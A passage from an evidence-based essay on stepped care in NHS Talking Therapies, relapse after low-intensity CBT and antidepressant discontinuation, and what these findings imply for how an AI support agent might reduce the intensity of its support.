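The manual's March 2024 revision was still the current one on NHS England's website at the end of August 2026. One purpose of the scheduled reviews is to avoid "excessive doses of therapy".

The condition for stepping up is fairly concrete, in that the patient still scores in the clinical range after low-intensity treatment. Stepping down should happen "when a less intensive treatment becomes more appropriate", but NHS England doesn't specify a score, a number of good weeks or a particular lighter treatment. A therapist can therefore arrange guided self-help for the teacher if they already think it would suit the teacher better, but the criterion doesn't help them decide if they are unsure.

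Shorter descriptions of the model often leave stepping down out. The introduction to the NHS England workforce census, for example, mentions only stepping up.

The guidance on how long therapy should last is closer to a rule. High-intensity treatment generally takes 12 to 20 sessions, and NHS England considers it good practice to offer some of these first and then hold a review. Treatment should continue if the patient hasn't recovered and there is reason to expect further improvement, from the same therapy or another one. In the better services, patients can have the full recommended number of sessions unless they recover earlier, so recovery is an accepted reason to stop early.

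Reaching the recovery threshold isn't a sufficient reason to discharge someone, however. NHS England lists discharging people as soon as they reach it among the practices that make a service's figures look better without helping patients. A service should first make sure patients have learned enough to stay well and have a plan for preventing relapse.

The practice would inflate recovery figures. If a patient's true PHQ-9 score is stuck at 11 and the typical measurement error is 2.2 points, as in the earlier example, she has about a one in four chance of scoring 9 or less at any one session. If the errors were independent from week to week, she would have a 68% chance of at least one such score in four sessions. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower. But a service that checked every week and discharged her at the first score below 10 would still have a good chance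 of recording a recovery that never happened. An agent that checked more often would have more chances to make the same mistake.

Besides continuing disability on the WSAS and a wish to return to work, NHS England gives unfinished relapse prevention as a reason to continue treatment at low scores. Some people, particularly those with less severe depression, would have got better over the weeks of treatment without it. They may reach a low score without learning anything that would help them next time, and a questionnaire can't distinguish them from people who did learn something useful.

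Before discharge, the patient and therapist write a relapse prevention plan. It records what helped, which stresses or setbacks are likely, and what the patient will do about them, which might include contacting the clinician for a booster session. One or more follow-up appointments three to six months after treatment can catch early signs of relapse. NHS England's manual also suggests that an app could take over some of this work by prompting people to fill in their questionnaires during the follow-up year, keeping the plan available, and giving them a way back to the service. This is a much narrower job than giving emotional support.

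The programme seems to put more emphasis on avoiding too little treatment than too much. NHS England considers nine to ten sessions per patient the best average for a service, above the current 8.6, and extra funding since 2024 is meant to pay for more sessions. A therapist who follows the manual would therefore lean towards continuing treatment when in doubt.

### A table with actual scores

The STEPS pilot trial had a more explicit rule. Hill and colleagues planned it at the University of Exeter for at least 60 people whom an interview had shown to have major depression. Half would go straight to CBT. The other half would start with guided self-help: five weekly lessons by post or email, and up to five half-hour consultations with a therapist, mostly by phone. At a sixth consultation the therapist would assess the patient, talk over their progress and apply these criteria:

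| PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 after guided self-help | What the therapist does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 0 to 9 | Tells the patient that treatment has ended | Discharge |
| 19 to 27 | 10 to 12 | Suggests discharge because of good progress | Patient chooses discharge or CBT |
| Below 19 | 10 to 12 | Suggests CBT to make further progress | Patient chooses discharge or CBT |
| Any score | 13 to 27 | Offers CBT | Step up |

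Every row of the table ends in either no treatment or more treatment, because the decision applies only to patients on the lowest step. The protocol had no corresponding table for patients who went on to CBT, who would have 8 to 20 sessions over at most 16 weeks. So even this protocol has no score at which a therapist should move someone from CBT to a lighter treatment.

The middle rows are meant to take progress into account. Hill and colleagues describe people who started at 19 or more and finished between 10 and 12 as having improved by around 50%, but the actual range runs from 37% (19 to 12) to 63% (27 to 10). A patient who went from 18 to 12 has improved almost as much as one who went from 19 to 12, but her therapist would recommend CBT instead of discharge because she started one point lower, a difference well within measurement error. This probably does little harm, since the patient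 makes the final choice.

The boundary between 12 and 13 gives odder results. If a man's score falls 14 points, from 27 to 13, he has lost more than half his symptoms, but the therapist still offers him CBT. If it falls only 7 points, from 19 to 12, the therapist suggests that he leave. This makes sense as a judgment of how many symptoms remain but less sense as a judgment of how well he responded, and the table uses both ideas.

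The top row has the opposite problem, because someone could start at 10, finish at 9 and lose their treatment after a change too small to mean anything. This seems to be rare in clinics. In *Enhancing Recovery Rates*, Gyani, Shafran and colleagues (2013) analysed 19,395 patients from the national programme's first year who all started in the clinical range. Only 411 (2.1%) finished below both cut-offs without reliable improvement.

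The top row resembles the instant discharge that NHS England warns against, but the decision comes after a complete course, not at the first low score, and the later lessons cover relapse prevention. The therapist also assesses the patient instead of relying on the total score. Still, the table uses only the PHQ-9. It leaves out anxiety and disability, and people who score 9 or less have no say in whether to continue.

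The pilot aimed to find out whether a full trial was feasible, including how many people would join and stay, how many would step up, and what patients and therapists thought of the arrangement. It did not set out to test these particular numbers. Hill and colleagues noted that services were using different criteria for stepping up, perhaps for lack of guidance, and that the best way to set up the system was unknown. The table is best read as a reasonable working rule from experienced researchers. A developer who adopted it for an agent would be using a rule for when to stop, written for people with a diagnosis who had just finished a course of treatment.

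### How patients move between steps

*Delivering stepped care* (Richards, Bower and colleagues, 2012) followed 7,698 patients through four NHS sites that were setting up stepped care. Staff at each site had designed their own version. The researchers helped run the discussions but did not influence the result.

The four versions were very different. One site gave 22 low-intensity treatments for every high-intensity one, while another gave twice as many high-intensity treatments as low-intensity ones. The share of patients who went straight to high-intensity therapy ranged from 3% to 45%. Some of this variation was deliberate, but much of it wasn't. At the site with the 22-to-1 ratio, experienced staff spent so much time assessing people that they had little left for therapy, and most patients ended up working through an internet programme alone. At another site, family doctors could refer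 directly to psychologists, which let many patients skip the low-intensity step.

At each site, fewer than 10% of patients stepped up from low-intensity to high-intensity treatment. About 30% of those in treatment dropped out without agreeing this with a therapist, so dropping out was much more common than stepping up. Richards and colleagues also recorded patients stepping down, but they discuss only the rate of stepping up.

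It is hard to tell from later sources how often patients step down. NHS England says its national reports cover how often patients move between steps, but the headline figures for 2025-26 don't include a count of step-downs. *Examining bi-directional change in sleep and depression symptoms*, a study of patients at eight London services, describes stepping down as an option. Clinicians and patients there chose the step together, based on need and how much symptoms had changed.

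Step-up rates are better documented and vary widely. Hill and colleagues report that they ranged from 0 to 50% across services in the national programme's first year. *The Role of Practice Research Networks (PRN)* gives the median from Gyani's analysis as 28%. The four-site study's figure was under 10%, probably partly because the two studies counted different people. Gyani and colleagues included only people who had finished treatment and had at least two sessions, while the four-site study counted everyone referred and ended while some were still being treated.

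### What happens where more people step up

In Gyani and colleagues' analysis, 40.3% of patients reliably recovered, but the rate ranged from 23.9% in the worst service to 56.5% in the best. Patients were more likely to recover in services that gave more sessions on average and in services that stepped up more of the people who had started with low-intensity treatment. Larger services and those with more experienced staff also did better.

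Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, found a similar pattern in data from 209 local areas in 2015-16. Rates of reliable improvement and reliable recovery were lower in areas where many patients had only low-intensity treatment, and highest where many had both low- and high-intensity treatment. Clark and colleagues concluded that services should give people who don't recover after guided self-help the chance to step up instead of discharging them.

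Neither study shows that stepping up caused the better results. Clark and colleagues had only area averages, so they couldn't check whether the patients who stepped up were the ones who recovered. An area with enough therapists to step people up may also have shorter waits and better supervision. Patients' initial severity doesn't seem to explain the result, since the average varied little between areas and adding it to the model made no difference. The most natural reading is still that some services were ending treatment too soon for people who remained unwell. That is a reason to be cautious about discharging people who are above the cut-off, but it has little bearing on the teacher, who is below it and might do well with less.

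Boyd and colleagues provide evidence that lighter treatment is often enough, at least to begin with. In its early years, the service they studied let the assessing clinician decide where each patient started, and those who seemed severe or complex waited for high-intensity therapy. The wait grew unacceptably long while low-intensity staff had spare capacity. The service then began starting nearly everyone on low-intensity treatment by default, and the share who began with high-intensity therapy fell from 23% to 7.6%. Patients treated under the new arrangement were 1.5 times more likely to recover.

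The comparison covered the service's second and fourth years, and other things changed between them. Staff became more experienced, and recovery rates were rising across the whole programme in its first three years. Shorter queues may also have helped, since Clark and colleagues found better outcomes where people waited less. Even so, a large shift towards lighter treatment did no visible harm to the average patient.

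This is compatible with the finding that areas with a lot of low-intensity-only treatment did worse, if outcomes depend on what happens after the first step. Starting with light treatment seems to work when people who don't improve get more treatment, and to work badly when they are discharged. For tapering, the equivalent safeguard would be a dependable way to increase support again, though neither study looked at patients who had stepped down.

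### Trials of the whole system

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Hill and colleagues report that in their earlier meta-analysis of 4,580 patients, stepped care did better than usual care by a standardised difference (d) of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.48). This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 5.5 points on the PHQ-9, as in the earlier example, the advantage would be just under 2 points. With a d of 0.34, a randomly chosen stepped-care patient would have a better outcome than a randomly chosen usual-care patient about 60% of the time.

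That is a worthwhile benefit for a whole health system, but the result doesn't show that stepping caused it. Usual care for depression is often very little care, so almost any organised programme might have done better. A harder test would compare stepped care with giving everyone full therapy from the start. As of 2014, no such trial had been large enough to answer the question, which is why Hill and colleagues were planning STEPS.

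The trials also varied widely in their treatments and their rules for moving people up, according to two systematic reviews cited by Boyd and colleagues. The reviews found stepped care generally effective compared with usual care, but an effect pooled across such different systems can't show which criterion works best. It is even weaker evidence for any rule about stepping down, because the central idea in these systems was to start with little support and add more.

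Researchers have had little success predicting at the outset how much treatment each person needs, which would be another way to reduce unnecessary treatment. Hill and colleagues write that no known characteristic, including the severity of the depression, predicts a patient's response well enough to choose the treatment. They cite an analysis of 2,470 people in which those with severe symptoms gained at least as much from low-intensity treatment as those with milder ones. (The same gain can still leave someone with severe symptoms in the clinical range, as when a score falls by 8 points from 22 to 14.) If the starting score is such a poor guide to how much help a person needs, services have to find out by trying a treatment and monitoring the results, and they probably have to do the same when reducing it.

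### Whether departures from the rules are mistakes

Services often depart from the written model, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the patient. The people given an unsupported internet programme got it because senior staff were busy with assessments, not because anyone had judged it right for them. The north-east England service sent some people with PTSD and social anxiety disorder to low-intensity treatment first, although NICE recommends high-intensity therapy for both from the start. Its managers knew this, but thought some help at once was better than a long wait for the right help. That choice is defensible given the service's queue, but it is a poor model for services without one.

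Other departures look like mistakes. NHS England reports that clinicians in worse-performing services don't know the clinical cut-offs or ignore them, and that these services discharge patients who are steadily improving but haven't yet recovered. Some apparent departures are what the manual intends, such as when a therapist keeps seeing the bus driver despite his score of 6 because he can't yet face work.

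Comparing patients' outcomes when clinicians followed a rule with outcomes when they didn't can help show whether the departures were errors or good judgement. Gyani and colleagues did this for the choice of therapy. NICE recommends CBT but not counselling for generalised anxiety disorder, and 54.2% of patients with that diagnosis reliably recovered with CBT, against 39.7% with counselling. For depression, where NICE recommends both, the rates were almost the same (40.0% and 38.3%). Giving counselling for generalised anxiety disorder was therefore probably a mistake on average, although therapists may have chosen it for patients whose lives were more difficult in ways that the data didn't capture.

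A similar comparison for stepping down would need a written criterion, and there isn't one. The guidance allows a therapist to step people down after the first good fortnight or never to do it at all. In the four-site study, the services couldn't supply the researchers with outcome data. Richards and colleagues added that this didn't make the decisions bad, because a clinician can judge progress by interview. They left open whether a formal rule based on questionnaire scores would have made the services more alike.

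Routine data are also poor at revealing mistakes about reducing care. NHS England recommends that services review the records of every patient who didn't recover, ask what might have helped, and change their practice accordingly. It cites a report in which this raised the recovery percentage from the mid-40s to the mid-60s. But this method can only find patients who got too little treatment or the wrong kind. Someone who recovers after eighteen sessions but needed only ten counts as a success, so nobody reviews the record. Someone discharged too early also counts as a success if they relapse after their last score. Services can therefore get better at stepping up care without learning much about when to step it down.

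A developer could train an agent on thousands of therapists' past decisions to continue, reduce or stop support. Some of those decisions would reflect careful judgement about the patient, but others would reflect a waiting list, a vacant post or a therapist who hadn't looked at the scores. Unless the records gave the reason for each decision, the agent would learn to imitate both kinds, even though it has no waiting list.

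## Whether recovery shows that support can be reduced

A rule that reduces support when a PHQ-9 score falls relies on a short argument:

1. The person's score is low.
2. Someone with a low score is well.
3. Someone who is well now will stay well with less support.
4. So the agent can reduce its support.

Doctors reason similarly when they take a cast off a leg. This works because an X-ray shows the bone itself, and a healed bone will hold without the cast. A PHQ-9 score measures how someone feels while they still have support, so the third premise is much weaker than it looks.

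### Low scores and being well

The first premise can fail because of measurement error, missing answers, or users who adjust their answers to keep the agent's attention. An agent can deal with some of these problems by waiting for several low scores from separate fortnights.

The second premise is harder to defend, because "low" on the PHQ-9 means anything from 0 to 9. Someone who finishes treatment with a score of 5 to 9 is below the cut-off but still has residual symptoms of depression. Ali, Rhodes and colleagues (2017), in *How durable is the effect of low intensity CBT*, argue that many such people have got partly better but never really recovered. They cite research that reserves "recovery" for people who have been free of symptoms for 6 to 12 months, and by that standard nobody has recovered on the day treatment ends.

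A high PHQ-9 total is a stronger reason to keep helping someone than a low total is to stop. Similarly, a worrying answer to the questionnaire's item on suicidal thoughts deserves more weight than a reassuring one.

A developer could strengthen the second premise by requiring scores below 5 on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, and little disability on the WSAS, for several months. People who met that standard would be well by almost any definition, but meeting it still wouldn't show how they would do with less support.

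### Three people who score 7

Suppose three people, each with a PHQ-9 score of 15, start talking to a support agent every evening. Three months later, they all score 7.

The first is a nurse who noticed that she cancels plans when she feels low and then feels worse. She now keeps at least one plan a week whatever her mood, and she would continue to do so without the agent.

The second is a plumber who was miserable after his divorce and has recovered, as he would have without help. NHS England warns about this kind of natural recovery, in which the patient learns nothing that would protect him from a relapse. He doesn't need support now, but another bad year could make him just as miserable.

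The third is a retired cook who lives alone. She feels all right because she talks to the agent every evening, and without those conversations she would soon be depressed again.

With some invented numbers, their situations look like this:

| Person | Score now, with support | Score next month with less support | Score with less support after a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Plumber | 7 | 7 | 15 |
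| Cook | 7 | 14 | 18 |

The agent has only the first column of scores. In statistical terms, each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their score with the current support, and Y(0), their score with less. The immediate harm from reducing support is Y(0) − Y(1), which is 0 for the nurse and the plumber and 7 for the cook. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time, and until the support changes, the agent can observe only Y(1).

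More questionnaires wouldn't solve this. If the cook scored 7 every week for a year, that would only show that the conversations were still working. Asking people about their lives would help more. The cook might explain that the evenings keep her going, and the nurse might describe what she does when her mood drops. But people often don't know why they got better, so the plumber could sincerely believe that the agent saved him and be mistaken.

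### Relapse after low-intensity treatment

Ali and colleagues followed people whose support had ended after they recovered. The researchers invited patients from one service in West Yorkshire who had completed low-intensity CBT, had agreed with their practitioner to end treatment, and scored below the cut-off on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. Of about 2,100 who seemed eligible, 439 took part. Participants had attended about seven appointments on average, and their mean PHQ-9 score had fallen from 13.6 to 3.4.

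The researchers then collected both questionnaires every month for a year. They counted a relapse when either score was back in the clinical range and at least 5 points higher than at the last treatment session. An estimated 52.8% of participants relapsed within twelve months. Of the relapses, 49% came within two months of the end of treatment and 79% within six.

Residual depression was the only clear predictor of relapse. At any point in the year, the 31.4% of participants who finished with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 were relapsing at almost twice the rate of those who finished with a score of 0 to 4 (hazard ratio 1.9). About 80% of the higher-scoring group relapsed. Initial severity, early progress, number of sessions, family history and unemployment did not predict relapse, and neither did residual anxiety once the researchers had accounted for residual depression.

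Ali and colleagues recommend that treatment ideally continue until both scores are below 5. This would help, but more than half of the people who go on to relapse would still have their support reduced. Out of every 100 participants, about 53 relapsed. About 25 of them were among the 31 with residual depression, and the other 28 were among the 69 with minimal symptoms, a relapse rate of about 40% for that group.

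Some of the relapses may have been measurement error. Someone whose true PHQ-9 level stays at 8 could score 7 at the last session and later score 12 or more, which would count as a relapse. With the 2.2-point standard error from the earlier example, the chance of scoring that high is about 3% each month, or about one in three over twelve months if the errors are independent. For someone whose true level stays at 3, the chance over the whole year is below 1%. Error alone could therefore make residual symptoms look more dangerous than they are, but it is unlikely to explain most of the relapses, because so many participants had very low scores to begin with.

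There are also reasons to think the true relapse rate was higher. The researchers lost track of some participants, who may have stopped replying because they were depressed again. People who joined the study had finished treatment with slightly lower depression scores than those who didn't.

A more basic problem is that everyone in the study had stopped treatment. One would expect the cluster of early relapses if ending support caused them, but also if some people had their last session in an unusually good week. Without a similar group who continued treatment, the study can't show how many relapses further support would have prevented.

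Delgadillo, Rhodes and colleagues (2018), in *Relapse and recurrence of common mental health problems after low intensity CBT*, followed the same participants for a second year. By then an estimated 65.8% had become unwell again, and most of those who relapsed did so in the first year. Delgadillo and colleagues put the usual relapse rate after full-length CBT at about 30% and suggest that halving the length and intensity of treatment may halve how long its effects last. The difference between low-intensity and full-length CBT may be smaller than that, because *Long-term outcomes at 24- and 36-month follow-up in the intervention arm*, a study of a Norwegian service modelled on the English one, cites relapse rates after CBT for depression of 29% in the first year and 54% by the second. These figures come from different patients, and monthly questionnaires probably pick up brief relapses that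 less frequent checks would miss.

Buckman, Saunders and colleagues (2018) found fewer relapses in a small study in two London services, *Attentional Control as a Predictor of Response to Psychological Treatment for Depression*. They recruited 69 patients who started on low-intensity treatment. Of the 33 who finished treatment scoring below 10 on the PHQ-9, 7 relapsed within a year, and another 4 went back above the cut-off without meeting the full definition of relapse. The researchers contacted patients only at about 6 and 12 months, apart from those who came back for treatment, so they could easily have missed short relapses. Six of the 7 who relapsed had finished treatment with residual symptoms.

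Buckman and colleagues also asked patients to rate how well they could focus and shift their attention. Those who later relapsed had averaged 42 on this scale before treatment, compared with 49 for those who stayed well, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for residual symptoms. The scale is promising because it measures something other than current mood, but only seven patients relapsed, so a couple of people could have changed the result.

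### The ANTLER trial

To find out whether people who are well still need their support, researchers have to withdraw it from some of them at random. The closest large example is ANTLER, an antidepressant trial in 150 general practices in England, reported in *Antidepressant medication to prevent depression relapse in primary care* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2021). Its 478 participants had a history of repeated or long-treated depression and had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, most of them for more than three years. All felt well enough to consider stopping. Their average PHQ-9 score was just under 4, so by the usual criteria they had very few symptoms left to treat.

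The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to continue and 240 to stop. Most of those who stopped took half their usual dose for a month, then half the dose every other day for another month, and then a placebo. Those on fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly, switched to the placebo a month earlier. All the capsules looked identical, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was taking what.

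Over 52 weeks, 39% of those who continued taking an antidepressant relapsed, compared with 56% of those who stopped (hazard ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.70). The threshold for relapse was fairly low, requiring at least two depressive symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest that lasted two weeks or more. Only about half of those who relapsed after stopping went back to an antidepressant.

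If 100 of these people stopped their medication, about 44 would get through the year without a relapse. About 39 would relapse but would have done so even if they had continued, and the remaining 17 would relapse because they stopped. This breakdown assumes that stopping doesn't protect anyone from relapse. The third premise is therefore true for many people and false for a substantial minority.

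A trial can estimate the size of these groups without showing which group a particular person belongs to. Paul Lanham, a patient representative who helped design ANTLER, took citalopram. When people asked whether it helped, he said, "I have no idea of what I would be like without it".

Duffy and colleagues tested whether people's symptoms at the start could identify those who could stop safely. The hazard ratio for stopping was 2.34 among people with fewer depressive symptoms and 1.80 among those with more. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and a step-down rule would need the ratio to be lower, not higher, among people with fewer symptoms. The estimates were imprecise, so it remains possible that stopping is modestly safer for people with lower scores.

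This result is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding about residual symptoms because the two studies addressed different questions. Ali and colleagues predicted who would relapse after treatment ended, whereas a step-down rule must be based on whose risk would rise because support was reduced. Someone with residual symptoms might be likely to relapse whether or not they had more support, and someone without symptoms might be well only because of the support they receive. Duffy and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which residual symptoms made no clear difference to how much antidepressants protected people.

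A person's history may be more useful than their current score. In ANTLER, the hazard ratio for stopping was 2.66 among people who first became aware of depression before age 32 and 1.43 among the others (p = 0.03). The researchers tested several such comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance.

Smaller studies of people who stop antidepressants haven't found a reliable predictor of relapse. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation*, 35% of patients relapsed, and their average depression score before stopping was almost the same as that of patients who stayed well (3.7 and 3.8). In *Low predictive power of clinical features for relapse prediction after antidepressant discontinuation*, patients who later relapsed did have more symptoms before stopping, but how much patients worsened soon after stopping did not predict relapse.

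ANTLER's average scores would also have given little warning. At 12 weeks, when the two groups differed most, the people who had stopped averaged 6.3 on the PHQ-9 and those who had continued averaged 4.1, both well below the cut-off. But when asked directly, 44% of those who had stopped said they felt worse, compared with 21% of those who had continued. By 52 weeks the average scores were almost equal again, partly because 39% of the people assigned to stop had gone back to an antidepressant. Being able to restart treatment probably prevented a good deal of harm.

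### Stopping slowly and stopping with help

How people stop taking antidepressants seems to matter too. Psychiatric News' *slow tapering of medication and psychological support limits depression relapse* covers a network meta-analysis published in *Lancet Psychiatry* in December 2025. A network meta-analysis combines trials of different treatments, so it can compare two strategies even if few trials tested them against each other. This one included 76 trials and 17,379 people whose depression or anxiety had fully or partly remitted on antidepressants. It counted tapering as slow if it took more than four weeks.

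The table compares each strategy with stopping abruptly. The last column is a rough calculation from the published risk ratios and numbers needed to treat.

| Strategy | Relative risk of relapse (95% interval) | Relapses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Stop abruptly | 1 | 39 |
| Taper slowly | 0.81 (0.56 to 1.18) | 31 |
| Continue on a reduced dose | 0.62 (0.42 to 0.92) | 24 |
| Taper slowly with psychological support | 0.52 (0.38 to 0.72) | 20 |
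| Continue on the standard dose | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.58) | 20 |
| Continue with psychological support | 0.40 (0.26 to 0.61) | 15 |

People who tapered slowly with psychological support did about as well as people who stayed on their medication. Slow tapering alone may help, but its interval is also consistent with no benefit. With psychological support, fast and slow tapering had the same estimated relative risk, 0.52, though the interval for fast tapering was much wider (0.27 to 1.01). Psychological support may therefore matter at least as much as tapering speed.

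This evidence is limited, despite the number of trials. The Mental Elf, a site that summarises mental health research, notes that only 5% of participants received psychological support. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers calls the review the most comprehensive to date but says the certainty of its evidence is mixed.

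These results are encouraging for an agent that helps someone come off medication, but less so for one that tapers its own conversations. In the trials, people got psychological support while their dose went down. An agent that talks to the cook less often is reducing the support itself, and nothing replaces it unless somebody arranges a substitute. The nearest equivalent in the table is slow tapering alone, whose benefit is uncertain.

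For people stopping antidepressants in England, NICE's *Quality statement 4* (2023) recommends that the patient and clinician agree on stopping and on the pace, and that the dose be reduced in stages. The clinician watches for withdrawal symptoms and returning depression, and makes the next reduction only when any withdrawal symptoms have gone or become tolerable. Each reduction tests the third premise, so the clinician doesn't have to assume beforehand that it is true.

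### How far conversation resembles a drug

Stopping an antidepressant has physical effects that stopping a conversation doesn't. The review *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* lists nausea, dizziness, insomnia, irritability and low mood among the possible withdrawal symptoms. Some of these would raise a PHQ-9 score even if depression had not returned. At 12 weeks in ANTLER, people who had stopped reported an average of 3.1 new or worsening symptoms from a list of 15, compared with 1.3 among those who had continued. Some of the 17 extra relapses per 100 people may therefore have been withdrawal. If so, the trial overstates the risk of reducing support that doesn't cause withdrawal symptoms.

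On the other hand, Duffy and colleagues think the gap between the groups in ANTLER would probably have been larger without a placebo. People who stopped their medication still took a capsule every day and didn't know for certain that anything had changed, although 71% of them guessed correctly at some point. An agent can't reduce its conversations without the user noticing, and the user may take it badly, as some people did when companies withdrew their AI companions.

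Encouraging people to stop taking an antidepressant may also raise their risk of relapse, whether or not they stop. *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication* reports a primary care trial in which only 4 of the 70 people encouraged to stop did so, compared with 6 of 76 in the control group. Yet 26% of the encouraged group relapsed, compared with 13% of the control group, and the difference was not linked to actually stopping. It was only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, some people may find it unsettling to hear that they no longer need help.

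Conversation also has an advantage over medication because it can teach people things they remember afterwards. Delgadillo and colleagues contrast the relapse rate of about 30% after CBT with rates of 50% or more after people stop antidepressants. Something like the nurse's weekly plan might account for the difference. But an agent's conversations may not teach anything. If they mainly provide company or reassurance, as they do for the cook, the benefit may end when the conversations stop, much like a drug's.

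ANTLER's participants also differed from many users of general-purpose assistants. They were 54 on average, and more than nine in ten had been through at least three episodes of depression. Many assistant users have never had one, and their chance of relapse would presumably be much lower. So it would be a mistake to predict that 17 in 100 users would relapse because an agent cut back. The trial is better evidence that a low score during support can't establish that the support is unnecessary. A developer could find out how often it is necessary by running a similar trial with willing users.

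### Relapse prevention, follow-up and booster sessions

Therapists have a good reply to much of this. When they end treatment, they help the patient write a relapse prevention plan, check on them three to six months later, and may offer a booster session if things go wrong. The third premise then becomes the more modest claim that someone who is well now will stay well with less support if it is the right kind.

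Trials give this reply some support. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, pooled 21 comparisons between usual care and psychological treatment designed to prevent relapse, with 2,715 people who had recovered from depression. Over an average of 16 months, the treatment reduced the risk of relapse by 24% (relative risk 0.76, 95% interval 0.68 to 0.86). About 35% of treated people relapsed, which implies about 46% with usual care, or roughly 11 fewer relapses for every 100 people treated.

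Results for anxiety are less consistent, and the meta-analysis found only two trials. In one, by White and colleagues, patients had already come off their anxiety medication. Over 21 months, 5.2% of those who had maintenance CBT relapsed, compared with 18.4% of those who only had assessments. In the other, by Scholten and colleagues, adding CBT while patients stopped antidepressants made no visible difference, as 67% relapsed with it and 65% without it.

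These trials mostly tested further courses of therapy. They show that people who have recovered can benefit from more treatment of a particular kind, but not that a written plan makes it safe to give them less. The evidence for booster sessions is even less direct. Ali and colleagues suggest them for adults, but the review they cite covers children and adolescents. Delgadillo and colleagues also point out that a low-intensity course of fewer than eight sessions doesn't usually leave time for intensive relapse prevention or boosters.

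Follow-up also usually starts too late. In Ali and colleagues' study, about half of the relapses had happened by the end of the second month and 70% by the end of the fourth. A first appointment at three months would be too late to catch most of these people early, and by six months nearly four in five of the relapses had already happened. Follow-up would need to start within weeks. Ali and colleagues propose less frequent booster sessions or lighter self-management support, particularly over the first four to six months, with a named case manager who responds when someone gets worse.

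An agent could easily keep up the frequent contact, asking someone every fortnight how they were doing, reminding them of their plan, and noticing if they had stopped doing the things that helped. But Ali and colleagues' participants filled in questionnaires every month, and more than half relapsed anyway. The researchers gave those who relapsed information about support and encouraged them to go back for care. Checking on people finds relapses sooner, but it probably won't prevent many unless it leads to more help before they become ill again.

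How much this would help the three people who score 7 depends on why they are well. The plumber could probably gain a lot from a few sessions on what to do if his mood drops again, though he feels fine and might not see the point. The nurse already has most of a plan. The cook could write an excellent plan and still have nobody to talk to in the evening, so she would need some other company before the agent reduced its support.

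## What support intensity means for an agent, and the reasons to reduce it

The retired cook's agent can talk to her every evening or talk to her less, but it can also adjust one part of its support at a time. It could answer whenever she writes but stop sending the first message. It could also talk for as long as she likes and ask more often whom she has seen that week. A therapist has less room to do this, because a patient who comes every three weeks instead of every week gets less of every kind of support.

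### Five parts that can change separately

Support intensity means how much support an agent gives. A developer could change at least five parts of it independently:

| Part | What doing less looks like | Nearest clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The agent sends the first message once a week instead of daily, or never | Spacing out sessions |
| Length | It brings conversations to a close sooner | Half-hour consultations instead of 50-minute sessions |
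| Kind of help | It asks the user for a plan instead of writing one | Guided self-help, roughly |
| Availability | It answers only at certain hours, or a set number of times a week | None in a course of therapy |
| How personal it is | It sounds less like a friend and brings up less of the user's life | None |

Either the user or the agent can start a conversation, whereas in a clinic the appointment determines both who starts and how often they talk. The agent's unprompted messages are probably the safest thing to cut first, because the user can still write whenever she wants. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health chatbot, follows each conversation with a summary, suggestions and personalised openings for the next one. Its maker could drop the openings without making Ash harder to reach.

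Guided self-help is only a rough match for prompting. It leaves most of the work to the patient, but so does good high-intensity therapy, in which therapists ask questions that lead patients to their own answers. Prompting can also take more time than doing the task, even though the agent does less of the work. An agent can write a difficult email in ten seconds, while helping someone write it herself might take fifteen minutes.

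Nobody can reach a Talking Therapies practitioner at two in the morning, so the programme has never needed a rule for withdrawing that kind of access. Crisis lines offer help at night, but they don't follow one person for months. Night-time access may matter most to the people who are least well. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of ChatGPT histories, people with more depressive symptoms had a larger share of their conversations at night.

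Therapists also don't make a practice of becoming less personal as a patient improves. They try to keep a good working relationship until the last session. Ash users who rated their working relationship with Ash higher in week two had improved more by week six. This is only a correlation, but it gives developers no reason to think that making an agent colder would be a gentle way to taper support.

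An evening in the nurse's fourth month shows how one part of support can change while the others stay the same. She tells the agent that her manager has put her on nights for the third weekend running, and asks it to write a complaint. In her first month it would have written one. Now it replies just as fast and in the same tone, agrees that three weekends is a lot, and asks how she got a shift changed last time. She remembers that she offered a swap, and writes two sentences proposing another. The agent suggests cutting the apology at the start. Then she talks about her sister's wedding for twenty minutes, and the agent doesn't hurry her.

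The agent has cut back only on solving her problems. If she had written that a patient had died on her shift and she couldn't think straight, the agent could have gone back to direct help in its next reply, without a referral or a wait.

### Changing intensity without changing therapist

Clinics rarely adjust treatment this finely, since different staff deliver the two steps. Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, evaluated an exception. Ten therapists in four services, all trained at both levels, treated 43 patients between June 2022 and January 2024. The researchers chose patients who seemed likely to need more than low-intensity treatment, for example because their main problem had lasted over two years. (In Norway's close equivalent of the programme, the same therapists provide both levels as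 a matter of course.)

The therapists usually began with low-intensity techniques, such as planning activities, and added high-intensity ones, such as work on core beliefs, if the patient needed them. They used their own judgement and supervision to decide when to move back and forth between the two, and no score triggered a change. On average, 52.5% of a patient's treatment was low-intensity, 25.6% was high-intensity and the rest mixed the two.

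Thew and colleagues compared these patients with similar ones who had started on low-intensity treatment and then stepped up in the usual way:

| Outcome | Blended treatment (37 patients) | Usual stepping up (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Total session time | 8.6 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Length of treatment | 148 days | 269 days |
| Missed or cancelled sessions | 1.6 | 2.6 |
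| Reliable recovery | 54.1% | 44.7% |
| Reliable deterioration | 13.5% | 6.5% |

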